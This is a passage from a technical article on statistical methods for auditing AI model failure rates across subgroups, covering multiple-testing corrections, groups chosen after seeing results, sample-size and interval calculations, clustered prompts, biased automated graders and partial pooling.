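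The certification test's advantage over the t-test was small here but larger for skewed data. In a simulation with an exponential distribution, the certification test detected 60% of violations of 0.10, compared with 28% for the t-test.

Both papers prove control of the false flag rate only for groups that don't overlap, yet both apply their methods to overlapping groups in the COMPAS data. The later paper reports, again with 90% confidence, that the positive predictive value was at least 2.51 points higher for African-American defendants than for Caucasian defendants. Tang and colleagues call this a stronger certificate than the earlier bound of 1.87 points. The 2.51-point bound certifies a violation if the tolerance is 1 point, but not if it is 3 points.

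The two bounds are not directly comparable, because the later audit used 2,174 people instead of 2,525. Its theory also assumes that the error in the target is negligible. The target is the value for Caucasian defendants, calculated from the same limited data, so its error is probably not negligible and the bound may be too tight. The bootstrap accounts for this error by recalculating the target in each new sample.

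The later paper also gives separate 90% bounds for many small intersections, including one with only 27 people, without correcting for the number of groups.

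## What changes when the groups are chosen after seeing the results?

Cherian and Candès listed their user groups before testing any of them. Developers also want to find weaknesses that nobody thought to list, and software can search for them. When software forms a group, the validity of an ordinary p-value for that group depends on what information the software used.

A *fixed taxonomy*, such as AILuminate's 12 hazards, exists before the evaluation. In a *text-based grouping*, software sorts the items by topic, without using the grades. In a *results-based grouping*, software searches the grades for groups with high failure rates. All three produce many groups to test, so they all need a correction for multiple testing. But only a results-based grouping makes the p-value for a single group wrong even before that correction.

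Suppose an auditor takes the same forty subgroups of 100 prompts, each with a true failure rate of 10%, and compares the 20 with the highest observed failure rates to the 20 with the lowest. The two halves will typically show failure rates of about 12.4% and 7.6%. Each half has 2,000 prompts, so an ordinary test gives a p-value of about 0.0000004, even though all forty true rates are equal. A Bonferroni correction would change nothing, because the auditor ran only one test. The p-value is misleading because the test assumes that subgroups with high failure rates by chance could fall in either half, but the auditor put them all in the same one.

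If the auditor had instead divided the forty subgroups by topic, unlucky batches could have landed on either side of the division, and the ordinary p-value would be valid. This holds only if the auditor doesn't use the grades to choose the grouping. An auditor who builds five trees from the text and keeps the one with the most striking gap is still choosing the grouping based on results.

### A tree built from the text of the items

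*EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is a method for finding a language model's weaknesses on a benchmark. It builds a tree in four steps:

1. A language model describes the capability that each item tests, without mentioning the item's specific content.
2. A second model turns each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers.
3. A clustering algorithm divides the items into groups with similar numbers, then divides each group again, and continues down to single items.
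4. A language model names each group by summarising the descriptions below it.

These steps do not use the evaluated model's answers. On MATH, a benchmark of mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini failed 25% of the items about combinations and arrangements and 51% of those about geometry with trigonometry.

To list weaknesses, the user chooses a limit, and EvalTree tests whether each group's failure rate is significantly above it. EvalTree uses a binomial test, which gives the probability of at least the observed number of failures if the true rate equalled the limit. It reports a group only if the group and all its sufficiently large children are significantly above the limit. For example, if a model is weak at algebra overall but good at basic arithmetic operations, EvalTree doesn't report algebra and searches lower in the tree for the weak parts.

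EvalTree also continues below a group that is not significantly above the limit, if the group is large enough. A strong child therefore can't keep a weak one from being tested, as it can in top-down testing of pooled rates. But the parent's test doesn't limit the number of tests below it.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues state that they do not correct these tests for multiple comparisons, so the significance level at each node does not hold for the whole list. They leave any adjustment to the choice of limit, which is a poor substitute for a correction because it changes what counts as a weakness instead of the error rate. If the user raises the limit from 30% to 40%, EvalTree will rarely flag a capability with a true failure rate of 30%. But a capability at exactly 40% still has up to a 5% chance of a false flag, and one at 35% no longer counts as a weakness.

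The rule about children prevents some false findings. If a group has two large children and all the true rates equal the limit, both children will be significant by chance at most 0.25% of the time. Near the bottom of the tree, however, the children are too small to test, so a group has to pass only its own test. Sixty such groups with true rates at the limit could produce up to three false weaknesses on average.

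The tree procedures described earlier could replace these uncorrected tests. HAT, for example, requires a tree fixed in advance, and a text-based tree meets that condition because it is built without using the grades. Because a single item is too little to test, the auditor would have to set a minimum group size before seeing the results and cut the tree off there.

Suppose the benchmark has 1,000 items, the limit is 30%, and one group has 50 items. An uncorrected test flags the group at 21 failures. Meinshausen's procedure would test it at level 0.05 × 50 / 1,000 = 0.0025, which requires 25 failures, and would keep the chance of any false weakness in the whole list to at most 5%. However, it would stop at groups where strong and weak children cancel out, so TreeBH with Simes' rule may suit a search for weaknesses better. An auditor who wants to keep the rule about children could use it as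 the filter in Focused BH, but the proof described earlier is for a different filter, which keeps only the most specific findings.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues checked EvalTree's lists on separate test items and found that the lists identified weaknesses more precisely than earlier methods did. This is some evidence that the lists as a whole are useful as they stand, but it doesn't show which entries are false.

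A named group in the tree is also not evidence of a distinct capability. Clustering algorithms always produce distinct clusters, even from a single population (*Testing for a difference in means of a single feature after clustering*, 2023).

### Searching the grades for weak groups

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) introduced SliceFinder, which searches for groups on which a model does badly. Each group is a combination of labels, such as men with a doctorate. In one example, a model that predicted income from census data had an average loss (a measure of prediction error) of 0.35 overall but 0.56 for the roughly 400 people with doctorates.

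SliceFinder can search in two ways. One grows a decision tree, repeatedly splitting the data by the question that best separates the model's errors from its correct predictions. The other starts with groups defined by one label and, in the reverse of top-down testing, adds a second label only to groups it has not flagged.

SliceFinder compares each group's average loss with that of the remaining data. It drops every group whose gap, measured in standard deviations, is below a threshold, then tests the rest with *alpha-investing*, which starts with an error budget such as 5%. Each test uses part of the budget and each rejection adds some back, so the analyst doesn't need to know the number of tests in advance. Alpha-investing limits the marginal FDR, which is the expected number of false findings divided by the expected number of findings.

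Dropping the small gaps first invalidates the p-values this guarantee depends on. Suppose 300 groups of 20 people do not differ from everyone else, and the threshold is 0.4 standard deviations, a value Chung and colleagues used in their experiments. About 11 groups will exceed the threshold by chance. In a group of 20, a gap of 0.4 standard deviations is 0.4 × √20 = 1.8 standard errors, so all 11 will have p-values below 0.04. SliceFinder tests only those 11, and each rejection restores some of its budget, so it could report them all.

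Larger groups are safer because chance almost never produces a gap of 0.4 standard deviations in a group of 200. At that size, the gap threshold protects the auditor from false findings better than the significance test does.

FairTree (Debelak, 2026) makes the search for groups part of the test. To check whether errors depend on age, it orders the items by the user's age and keeps a running total of how far each error is above or below the average. If age makes no difference, the total fluctuates around zero. If the model does worse for young users, the total rises through the younger ages and then falls back. FairTree compares the total's greatest distance from zero with the greatest distance that chance would produce across all ages, so the p-value accounts for the choice of cutoff age.

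For unordered categories, such as essay topics, FairTree uses half the items to rank the categories by average error and the other half to test for a difference. With several characteristics, it applies a Bonferroni correction across them, splits on the one with the smallest p-value, and repeats the process in each resulting group.

Debelak simulated datasets with five characteristics and no real differences, and FairTree flagged a difference in 2.0–4.6% of them at the 5% level. At a sensitive setting, SliceLine, another search tool, flagged a difference in 94% of the datasets with 100 items and 26% of those with 500. At its default setting, SliceLine flagged no false differences but also missed every real one in the simulations that included them.

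FairTree corrects for the number of characteristics tested at each node, but not for the number of nodes. It therefore has only weak control of the family-wise error rate (FWER), like other top-down methods that test each node at an unadjusted 5% level.

An analysis can also find a real difference but attribute it to the wrong variable. In one simulation, boys and girls tended to write about different topics, and the model penalised writing on one topic regardless of the writer's sex. FairTree found a difference in every dataset but correctly identified the topic as its source in only 66% of them.

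### JANUS

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, propose a procedure called JANUS for checking suspected error patterns before reporting them. The auditor starts with a list of yes-or-no properties, such as whether a prompt is long. Errors on other items may suggest properties for the list, but errors on the items in the audit may not. The procedure then has five steps:

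1. Divide the items into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. In the discovery set, calculate the gap in failure rate between items with and without each property.
3. Create *decoys* by shuffling a property's labels among the items. This keeps the group sizes but breaks any link with the errors.
4. Find the smallest gap at which the estimated false share is at most 10%, and select the properties with gaps at least that large.
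5. Confirm a selected property only if its gap in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

The estimate in step 4 resembles the one behind BH, with decoys instead of p-values:

estimated false share = (number of properties × share of decoys that pass) / number of properties that pass

Repantis and colleagues first tried JANUS on an audit with a known weakness. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 a set of 160 questions about finding codes in linked tables, and made half of them harder by requiring a longer chain of lookups. The model failed on 65% of the questions with long chains and 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed six of ten properties. Five involved long chains, so they amount to one finding. The sixth was a lower failure rate when the relevant rows were near the ends of the tables.

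JANUS confirmed nothing on two public benchmarks of questions about long texts. It tested seven properties on 150 questions from MuSiQue and 41 properties on 115 questions from LongBench v2. In LongBench v2, SliceLine found groups with failure rates of 85–93%, compared with 51% overall. An auditor could easily have reported these groups as weaknesses.

Such a gap can be misleading. In a separate analysis of LongBench v2, items with many named entities and phrases had a failure rate 36 percentage points lower than other items in the discovery set, but only 5 points lower in the holdout set. The discovery p-value was 0.008 before adjustment and 0.28 after a BH adjustment for all 34 properties in that analysis.

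BH at 10%, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six properties in the first audit and none on the benchmarks. Repantis and colleagues also shuffled the errors among the items 50,000 times, so that any pattern a method reported was false. The table shows how often each method reported at least one.

| Audit | BH, before holdout | JANUS, before holdout | BH, confirmed | JANUS, confirmed |
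|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

BH made fewer false reports than JANUS in all three audits. JANUS did worst on LongBench v2, where it had only 100 decoys for 41 properties. If no decoy has a gap as large as the largest real one, the estimated false share is zero and JANUS selects that property. With 141 independent and interchangeable gaps, the largest would belong to a real property 41/141 = 29% of the time, not far from the 23% in the table. Using 1,000 decoys reduced the rate of confirmed false patterns from 8.4% to 3.7%, which is still higher than BH's rate.

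Finding nothing on the benchmarks is weak evidence that the model had no weaknesses there. Repantis and colleagues simulated audits of the same sizes with one real pattern, and JANUS confirmed a true gap of 15 points less than 10% of the time. To reach about 80% power, the gap had to be 36–37 points in the table and MuSiQue audits and 46–47 points in the LongBench v2 audit.

Repantis and colleagues do not claim that JANUS controls the FDR or outperforms BH. JANUS's list of properties is fixed before anyone sees the errors, so ordinary p-values are valid. An auditor can therefore use BH instead of decoys and keep the holdout check.

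### Splitting the data

When groups are chosen after seeing the results, the simplest remedy is to search for them in one half of the items and test them on the other half. In the example of 40 equal subgroups, the 20 that looked worst in the first half would, on average, do no worse than the others in the second. The correction can also be milder, because an auditor who searches 119 groups and finds three suspicious ones has only three hypotheses to test on the second half.

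Splitting the data leaves fewer items in each half, so standard errors are about 1.4 times as large and the search finds fewer real differences. In *Tree-Values*, Neufeld, Gao and Witten (2022) simulated data with 200 observations and found that decision trees grown on half the data detected fewer true splits than trees grown on all of it.

Splitting also works only if the auditor can assign new items to groups without looking at their results. A group such as "long prompts from users under 25" meets this condition. But suppose an auditor clusters users by how often the model fails them on several tasks, then assigns each user in the second half to the nearest cluster. This assignment uses the second half's failure rates, so those rates will differ between clusters even if all the users are alike.

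Gao, Bien and Witten (2020), in *Selective Inference for Hierarchical Clustering*, demonstrated the problem with simulated observations from a single population. Ordinary tests produced far too many small p-values, with or without data splitting.

An AI auditor can often avoid halving the data by writing new prompts for the groups that looked suspicious. The people who write the new prompts should not see which earlier ones failed, because they might copy whatever made those prompts difficult.

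### Adjusting the p-value for the search

Another remedy uses all the data for both the search and the test, and adjusts the p-value. An ordinary p-value is based on every dataset that chance could produce, but the adjusted one, called a *selective p-value*, is based only on those in which the algorithm would have chosen the same groups.

Suppose an algorithm separates two groups only if the gap between them is at least 2.5 standard errors. Chance produces a gap that large 1.2% of the time, so the selective p-value is the ordinary p-value divided by 0.012.

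| Observed gap | Ordinary p-value | Selective p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 standard errors | 0.003 | 0.22 |
| 4 standard errors | 0.00006 | 0.005 |
| 5 standard errors | 0.0000006 | 0.00005 |

A gap of 3 standard errors is barely larger than the search required, so it is weak evidence. A gap of 5 remains convincing.

For decision trees, *Tree-Values* gives a method that varies the gap between two groups, leaves everything else in the data unchanged, and calculates which gaps would still produce a tree containing both groups. In simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals for the gap contained the true value 83% of the time at the first level of the tree, 41% at the second and 55% at the third. Selective intervals did so about 95% of the time at every level. The selective test also confirmed more true splits than data splitting did.

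But selective intervals can be extremely wide when the real differences are small, because a slight change in the data would then produce a different tree. The calculation also assumes normally distributed outcomes with equal variance, an assumption that pass-or-fail grades do not meet. It covers only the algorithm's search, so if the auditor also dropped an uninteresting group by hand, the p-value would not account for that choice.

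The need for an adjustment depends on how strong the real differences are. In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) used a decision tree to find a group in simulated data, then computed an ordinary 90% interval for the group's average. These intervals contained the true value 36% of the time when there were no real differences, 89% when the differences were moderate and 91% when they were strong. An unadjusted search is therefore most misleading for a model with few real weaknesses.

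An auditor can also correct for every group that the search could have chosen, as Cherian and Candès's bounds do. The auditor can then choose among the groups after seeing the results, but the bounds widen as the number of possible groups grows. Bonferroni intervals also correct for every candidate. In a simulation by Neufeld, Perry and Witten with one true winner among several candidates, Bonferroni intervals for the apparent winner contained its true value 98% of the time overall, but only 81% of the time when the wrong candidate had won. In an audit that names the worst category, the interval would therefore be least reliable when the audit names the wrong one. Selective intervals avoid this problem, but Neufeld, Perry and Witten acknowledge that these intervals sometimes have almost no power.

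### Selective tests for clusters

Gao and colleagues apply the same idea to hierarchical clustering, which starts with single observations and repeatedly merges the two closest clusters. In one of their examples, two clusters were 4 units apart, and the algorithm would have found the same clusters at any distance of at least 2.8. They therefore calculate the p-value using only distances of 2.8 or more. The test assumes normally distributed data with a known variance. If the analyst has to estimate the variance, overestimating it still controls the error rate in large samples.

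Wu, Bien and Panigrahi (2026), in *Hierarchical Clustering With Confidence*, get more power by making the merges partly random. Their algorithm usually merges a close pair of clusters but sometimes a more distant one, with known probabilities. They use these probabilities to calculate a valid p-value at each merge. In their simulations, a small amount of randomness hardly affected cluster quality, but a larger amount clearly reduced it. Two runs on the same data can also produce different clusters, so an auditor should not keep rerunning the algorithm until an interesting group appears.

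Wu and colleagues also use the p-values to decide how many clusters to report. They work up from the smallest clusters and stop at the first merge with enough evidence against it. The chance of reporting too many clusters is at most 5%, not counting runs in which the algorithm has already mixed observations from different true clusters. HAT also limits unnecessary splits, but it limits their expected share rather than the chance of making any.

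An auditor would need these methods if, for example, they clustered harm categories by the failure rates of ten models and then tested whether the clusters' failure rates differed. EvalTree doesn't need them, because it forms its clusters from the text and tests them on the grades.

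## How much evaluation data, and of what quality, does a split need?

Each group needs enough items for a test to detect the differences worth reporting, however the auditor chooses the groups. The p-values can also be badly wrong if the test ignores links between items, or if the grader is less accurate in one group than in another. Correcting for multiple testing does not solve any of these problems.

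### How many items does a comparison need?

For two subgroups of equal size, an auditor can estimate the number of items needed in each:

items per subgroup = (*a* + *b*)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the true failure rates that the auditor wants to tell apart. The value of *a* depends on the significance level and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. The value of *b* depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%.

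To tell 10% from 15%, the auditor needs about 683 items per subgroup, because (*a* + *b*)² is 7.85, the term in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1275 = 0.2175, and the squared gap is 0.0025. A Bonferroni correction for 16 tests raises *a* to 2.96 and the requirement to about 1,254 items per subgroup.

| True failure rates | Items per subgroup at the 5% level | Items per subgroup at 5% / 16 |
|---|---|---|
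| 10% and 12.5% | 2,504 | 4,599 |
| 10% and 15% | 683 | 1,254 |
| 10% and 20% | 196 | 360 |
| 10% and 30% | 59 | 108 |

Testing at a significance level 16 times as strict takes less than twice as many items, while halving the gap to be detected takes nearly four times as many. The tolerance therefore affects how many items an audit needs more than the correction does.

Few safety evaluations have subgroups this large. SafetyFlow averages 88 prompts per subcategory, which gives an auditor comparing two subcategories 80% power only if the difference in rates is about as large as 10% versus 26%. JANUS, with 115 to 160 questions per audit, needed gaps of 36 to 47 points.

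Even very large benchmarks can't resolve small gaps. Chandrahas (2026), whose *evalci* software library includes this kind of power calculation, compared nine language models on a test of 14,042 questions. After a Holm correction for all 36 pairs, gaps of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 points between models ranked next to each other were not significant.

If one subgroup is small, adding items to the other soon stops helping. With 100 items in each and true rates of 15% and 10%, the gap has a standard error of 4.7 points. Raising the second subgroup to 10,000 items lowers this only to 3.6 points. Testing one subgroup against a fixed limit takes fewer items than comparing two subgroups, because the limit has no sampling error. A one-sided test at 5% needs about 250 items to detect a true rate of 15% when the limit is 10%.

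### Intervals for small subgroups

HarmBench's general harm category has only 22 items. If a model fails on two of them, the observed failure rate is 9%, but the 95% interval runs from about 2.5% to 28%. The model could rarely fail on such prompts, or it could fail on more than a quarter of them.

This is a *Wilson interval*. It contains every candidate true rate that is within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error calculated at that candidate rate. The more familiar method calculates a single standard error at the observed rate. Here that method gives an interval from −3% to 21%, which includes impossible negative rates, and its upper limit is too low.

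Arawjo tested these methods while developing evalstats, a software package for analysing AI evaluations. The table shows how often nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate in simulated pass-or-fail data, averaged over true rates from 2% to 98%.

| Method | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar method | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Bootstrap | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
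| Wilson | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |

The bootstrap does badly when failures are rare. If the true rate is 2%, a sample of 15 items contains no failures 74% of the time. Every bootstrap sample then also contains none, so the interval runs from 0% to 0%, while the Wilson interval for the same data runs from 0% to 20%.

The shortfall was smaller on samples from real benchmark results, where the bootstrap intervals contained the true rate 86% of the time at 15 items. Arawjo still advises against the bootstrap for fewer than 100 items, and evalstats reports no statistics for fewer than 15. The average AIR-Bench leaf has 18 prompts, barely above that minimum. Most subgroup comparisons are between separate sets of items, and Arawjo has not yet validated the package's intervals for gaps between such sets.

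### An 8-point gap from 12 videos

Subasi and Chudziak (2026), in *Where Does the Asymmetry Enter?*, audited a system that flags TikTok videos unsuitable for children. They rebuilt a published classifier, ran it on 790 test videos and grouped the results by language. The table shows how often the classifier wrongly flagged safe videos.

| Language | All videos | Safe videos | Safe videos flagged | 95% interval |
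|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnamese | 482 | 142 | 14 (9.9%) | 6–16% |
| English | 234 | 46 | 4 (8.7%) | 3–20% |
| Not detected | 74 | 12 | 2 (16.7%) | 5–45% |

The largest gap, 8 points between videos with no detected language and English ones, has a p-value of 0.59. If the classifier had flagged one fewer of the 12 safe videos, the rate would have been 8.3%, slightly below the English rate. Subasi and Chudziak also compared how often the classifier missed harmful videos, which made six comparisons in total. None was significant, even before a Holm correction.

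The group with no detected language has 74 videos, but only the 12 safe ones count towards this rate. Subasi and Chudziak estimate that the test had about 11% power. For the test to reach 80% power, the true rate in that group would have to be around 45–50%. An AI audit of unnecessary refusals has the same limitation, because only the harmless prompts count.

Subasi and Chudziak warn that people usually write up such a result as evidence of fairness. They did find a difference at an earlier step, where the system cuts each video's text to a fixed length before classifying it. The median Vietnamese video kept 57% of its text, compared with 76% for English (adjusted p = 0.042). The missing text may not affect the decisions, or there may be too few safe videos to detect its effect.

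### How to show that two rates are similar

An *equivalence test* can show that two rates are similar, which a non-significant difference can't. Its null hypothesis is that the true gap is at least as large as the tolerance, so rejecting it shows that the gap is smaller.

With a tolerance of 5 points, the auditor runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level. One tests whether the gap is below +5 points, and the other whether it is above −5. If both are significant, the auditor can report that the rates are within 5 points of each other. This is the same as checking that the 90% confidence interval for the gap lies entirely between −5 and +5.

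Suppose the observed failure rates are 10% and 11%.

| Prompts per subgroup | 90% interval for the gap, in points | Significantly different? | Shown to be within 5 points? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6.1 to 8.1 | no | no |
| 1,000 | −1.3 to 3.3 | no | yes |
| 10,000 | 0.3 to 1.7 | yes | yes |

With 100 prompts, the auditor can't conclude either that the rates differ or that any difference is too small to matter. With 10,000, the auditor can conclude both. The auditor has to fix the tolerance in advance, because with a tolerance of 9 points, even the smallest audit would have shown that the difference was too small to matter.

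If two subgroups both have a true rate of 10%, an equivalence test with a tolerance of 5 points needs about 620 prompts per subgroup for 80% power, and one with a tolerance of 2 points needs about 3,850.

To claim that every pair of subgroups is within the tolerance, the auditor needs every equivalence test to pass, but doesn't need to correct for multiple testing. If the claim is false, at least one pair has a gap outside the tolerance, and that pair has at most a 5% chance of passing its test. An auditor who lists only the pairs that passed does need a correction.

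In the earlier HAT example, the subcategories of category A had 10, 12 and 11 failures per 200 prompts, so HAT did not split it. The 90% intervals for all three pairwise gaps in failure rate fall within 5 percentage points of zero, which supports the stronger claim that the subcategories are similar. Not all of them fall within 3 points.

### Prompts from the same template

Evaluators often write several prompts from one template by changing a name or a detail. If the shared wording causes the model to fail on one of these prompts, it may fail on the rest too, so five such prompts can provide little more information than one.

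*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a standard formula for how much this linkage increases the variance:

design effect = 1 + ρ × (average prompts per template − 1)

ρ is the correlation between the results of two prompts from the same template. If a subgroup has 100 prompts from 20 templates and ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3, so the subgroup gives only about as much information as 33 independent prompts. At a failure rate of 10%, its standard error is 5.2 percentage points, compared with 3 for 100 independent prompts.

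A correction for multiple testing doesn't make up for this. Suppose all forty equal subgroups are built this way and the auditor treats the prompts as independent. Each test at the 5% level then has about a 26% chance of a false flag. A Bonferroni correction lowers that chance to about 6% per subgroup, not the intended 0.125%. The audit therefore still produces 2.5 false flags on average, more than the two it would produce with independent prompts and no correction.

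Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends *clustered standard errors*, which an auditor can calculate as follows:

1. For each template, subtract the number of failures expected at the subgroup's overall rate from the actual number.
2. Square these differences and add them up.
3. Take the square root and divide it by the number of prompts.

Suppose the model fails on all five prompts from each of two templates and on none from the other 18. The overall failure rate is 10%, so the expected number of failures per template is 0.5. The squared differences from 0.5 add up to 2 × 4.5² + 18 × 0.5² = 45, and the standard error is √45 / 100 = 6.7 points. If the ten failures had come from ten different templates, the standard error would have been 2.2 points.

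The clustering correction needs many templates. *GYROval* cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters, and with 11 to 20 clusters, tests at a nominal 5% level give false positives 8–12% of the time. *Position* (2025) argues against normal approximations in small evaluations and also found that clustered intervals can fail in small samples. A subgroup with 20 templates is therefore too small for the correction to be reliable.

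Shared templates can help if evaluators use each one in both subgroups. To compare younger and older users, for example, they could send the same prompts with only the stated age changed. They then compare the two versions of each prompt, so the template's difficulty largely cancels out. This rarely works for harm categories, because a prompt about cutting has no exact counterpart about eating disorders.

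### Repeated runs of the same prompt

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so evaluators sometimes run each prompt several times. Whether this helps depends on what the auditor wants to measure. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) distinguish two quantities in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Benchmark accuracy* is a model's accuracy on the fixed set of items in an evaluation. *Generalized accuracy* is its accuracy on all the similar items that the evaluation could have included.

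The same distinction applies to failure rates. Suppose the failure rate is 10%, and half the variance comes from differences between prompts and half from differences between runs of the same prompt.

| Data | Standard error for these prompts | Standard error for all similar prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 50 prompts, one run each | 3.0 points | 4.2 points |
| 50 prompts, ten runs each | 0.9 points | 3.1 points |
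| 500 prompts, one run each | 0.9 points | 1.3 points |

Running each of these 50 prompts ten times makes the estimate for them much more precise, but adds little precision about other prompts. Even with unlimited runs, the standard error for all similar prompts would stay at 3 points. An auditor who treated the 500 answers as 500 separate prompts would calculate 1.3 points, which is too large for these 50 prompts and far too small for all similar prompts. When estimating the rate for all similar prompts, the auditor can avoid this mistake by averaging each prompt's runs and calculating the standard error from those averages.

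A claim that a model does badly on prompts about cutting covers all such prompts, including those not in the test. But a developer checking whether a new version still passes a fixed set of tests may care only about those items. According to the summary in NIST's *New Report*, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. The same can happen with two subgroups.

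Keller and colleagues tested 22 language models on three benchmarks and separated the variance between questions from the variance between runs. The models NIST describes averaged about 83% on two tasks, reading tables and spotting invalid arguments. Answers to the same question were more consistent on the table task, but results varied more from question to question. An evaluator would therefore gain relatively more from adding new questions to the table task and from repeating runs of the argument task.

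### A grader that is stricter with one subgroup

Suppose a model fails on 10% of prompts in each of two subgroups, and an automated grader catches 90% of the failures in both. But it wrongly flags 2% of good responses in one subgroup and 8% in the other, perhaps because it mistakes medical detail for harmful advice. The observed failure rates are:

- 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%
- 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.08 = 16.2%

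The 5.4-point gap comes entirely from the grader. With 1,000 prompts per subgroup, it would be statistically significant about 94% of the time in a test at the 5% level, and dividing that level by 16 would only lower this to about 72%. Adding prompts would make this false finding more likely.

Grader error can also hide a real difference. If the true rate in the first subgroup were 16%, its observed rate would be 16.1%, almost the same as the second subgroup's 16.2%.

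Arawjo demonstrated the problem on 860 real essays on four topics by US students learning English. Six language models scored the essays for quality, and Arawjo averaged their scores. The averaged scores differed significantly between topics (p = 0.0002), and three of the six pairs of topics still differed after a Holm correction. But the scores from trained human raters did not differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). The models had scored essays on one topic too high and those on another too low.

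The models' average scores had passed a common check of agreement with the human raters. On a random sample of 30 essays per topic, agreement was 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect, which researchers conventionally call "substantial". This check pools all the items, so it can miss a bias in one subgroup. In one of Arawjo's simulations with pass-or-fail grades, the false positive rate was about 37% even though agreement was 0.81.

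### Correcting the grades

If the auditor knows the grader's error rates, a formula can recover the true failure rate:

true rate = (observed rate − false flag rate) / (catch rate − false flag rate)

In the example, this gives (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 10% for one subgroup and (16.2 − 8) / (90 − 8) = 10% for the other. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies this 1978 formula to language models used as graders and estimates the error rates from responses that people have also graded.

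The auditor has to estimate the error rates separately for each subgroup. If the auditor pooled the subgroups and used a false flag rate of 5% for both, the corrected rates would be 6.8% and 13.2%. The false gap would grow from 5.4 to 6.4 points.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a similar problem when comparing two language models on biology questions. Both graders tested were much less accurate for one model than for the other. Applying the same correction to both models made the worse one look better, with high confidence, and the same algebra applies to subgroups.

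Separate corrections require many human grades. In an example from Lee and colleagues, the grader accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Even with unlimited machine-graded answers, an interval 10 points wide would take about 200 human grades.

The formula can also give a less precise estimate than the human grades alone. Suppose people grade a random 200 of the 1,000 responses in each subgroup of the earlier example. The corrected gap would have a standard error of about 3.4 points, compared with 3.0 points for the gap estimated only from the human grades.

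Arawjo's package uses a more efficient method, *prediction-powered inference*. It compares the grader's scores with the human ones on the responses that have both, then uses the difference to adjust the result for the whole subgroup. It also gives the grader less weight when its scores follow the human ones less closely. The benefit is roughly that of having more human grades:

effective human grades = human grades / [1 − *r*² × (1 − human grades / all items)]

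Here *r* is the correlation between the grader's scores and the human ones. In the example, *r*² is 0.72 in one subgroup and 0.45 in the other, so 200 human grades are equivalent to about 475 and 311. The standard error of the gap falls to 2.2 points. On the essays, with 30 human-scored essays per topic, this method found a significant difference in only 5% of 300 random draws.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) also estimates separate error rates for different groups of responses, but groups them by the grader's confidence. It uses the human grades to set a plausible range for each error rate, which adds a little bias but reduces variance. Its estimates of the overall failure rate had up to about 30% less mean squared error than the best alternative, and improved most when human grades were few. An auditor could group responses by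 harm category instead, but each category would need its own human grades.

Arawjo recommends at least 30 human grades per group, chosen at random and not used to tune the grader. For forty subgroups, that means 1,200 human grades. At a 10% failure rate, the 30 grades for each subgroup would include only about three real failures, too few to measure what share of failures the grader misses in that subgroup.

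## Should subgroup differences be estimated instead of tested?

When a subgroup has few items, a test will miss most real differences, and the observed failure rate may be far from the true one. *Partial pooling* makes the estimate more stable by combining the subgroup's results with those of related subgroups. Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (2009) that analysts who pool this way usually don't need a separate correction for multiple testing.

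Gelman and colleagues object to the null hypothesis of exact equality because two real groups almost never have exactly equal rates. They therefore see little point in limiting how often an analyst wrongly rejects it. They worry more about claims that get the direction of a difference wrong or badly misstate its size. A Bonferroni correction widens the intervals around the estimates without changing the estimates, while partial pooling moves the estimates closer together.

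### The weighting formula

A *multilevel model* treats the true rates of the subgroups in a category as draws from one distribution. The distribution has a mean and a *spread*, which is the standard deviation of the true rates. In the simplest version, the pooled estimate for a subgroup is

pooled estimate = weight × subgroup's observed rate + (1 − weight) × category mean

weight = spread² / (spread² + standard error²)

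Suppose a model fails on 5 of a subgroup's 22 items (22.7%), in a category with a mean failure rate of 10% and a spread of 3 points. At a failure rate of 10%, the standard error for 22 items is 6.4 points, so the weight on the subgroup's own rate is 9 / (9 + 40.9) = 0.18. The pooled estimate is 0.18 × 22.7% + 0.82 × 10% = 12.3%.

The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of items and the spread. The observed rate is 22.7% in both rows.

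| Results | Spread of 1 point | Spread of 3 points | Spread of 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 failures in 22 items | 10.3% | 12.3% | 16.0% |
| 50 failures in 220 items | 12.5% | 18.8% | 21.4% |

*MESD* (2026), which compares how stable a model's explanations are across small intersections of user groups, defines the weight as items / (items + λ). In the example, λ is 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.03² = 100, so the category mean counts as much as 100 of the subgroup's own items.

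The auditor can estimate the spread from the results by subtracting the average squared standard error from the observed variance, as in Lum and colleagues' correction. If forty subgroups of 100 prompts each have the same true rate, the result of this subtraction is zero or negative about half the time, and every subgroup's pooled estimate is then the overall rate. If the estimated spread were 1.5 points, a subgroup with an observed rate of 17% would have a pooled estimate of 11.4%.

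### How pooling acts as a correction

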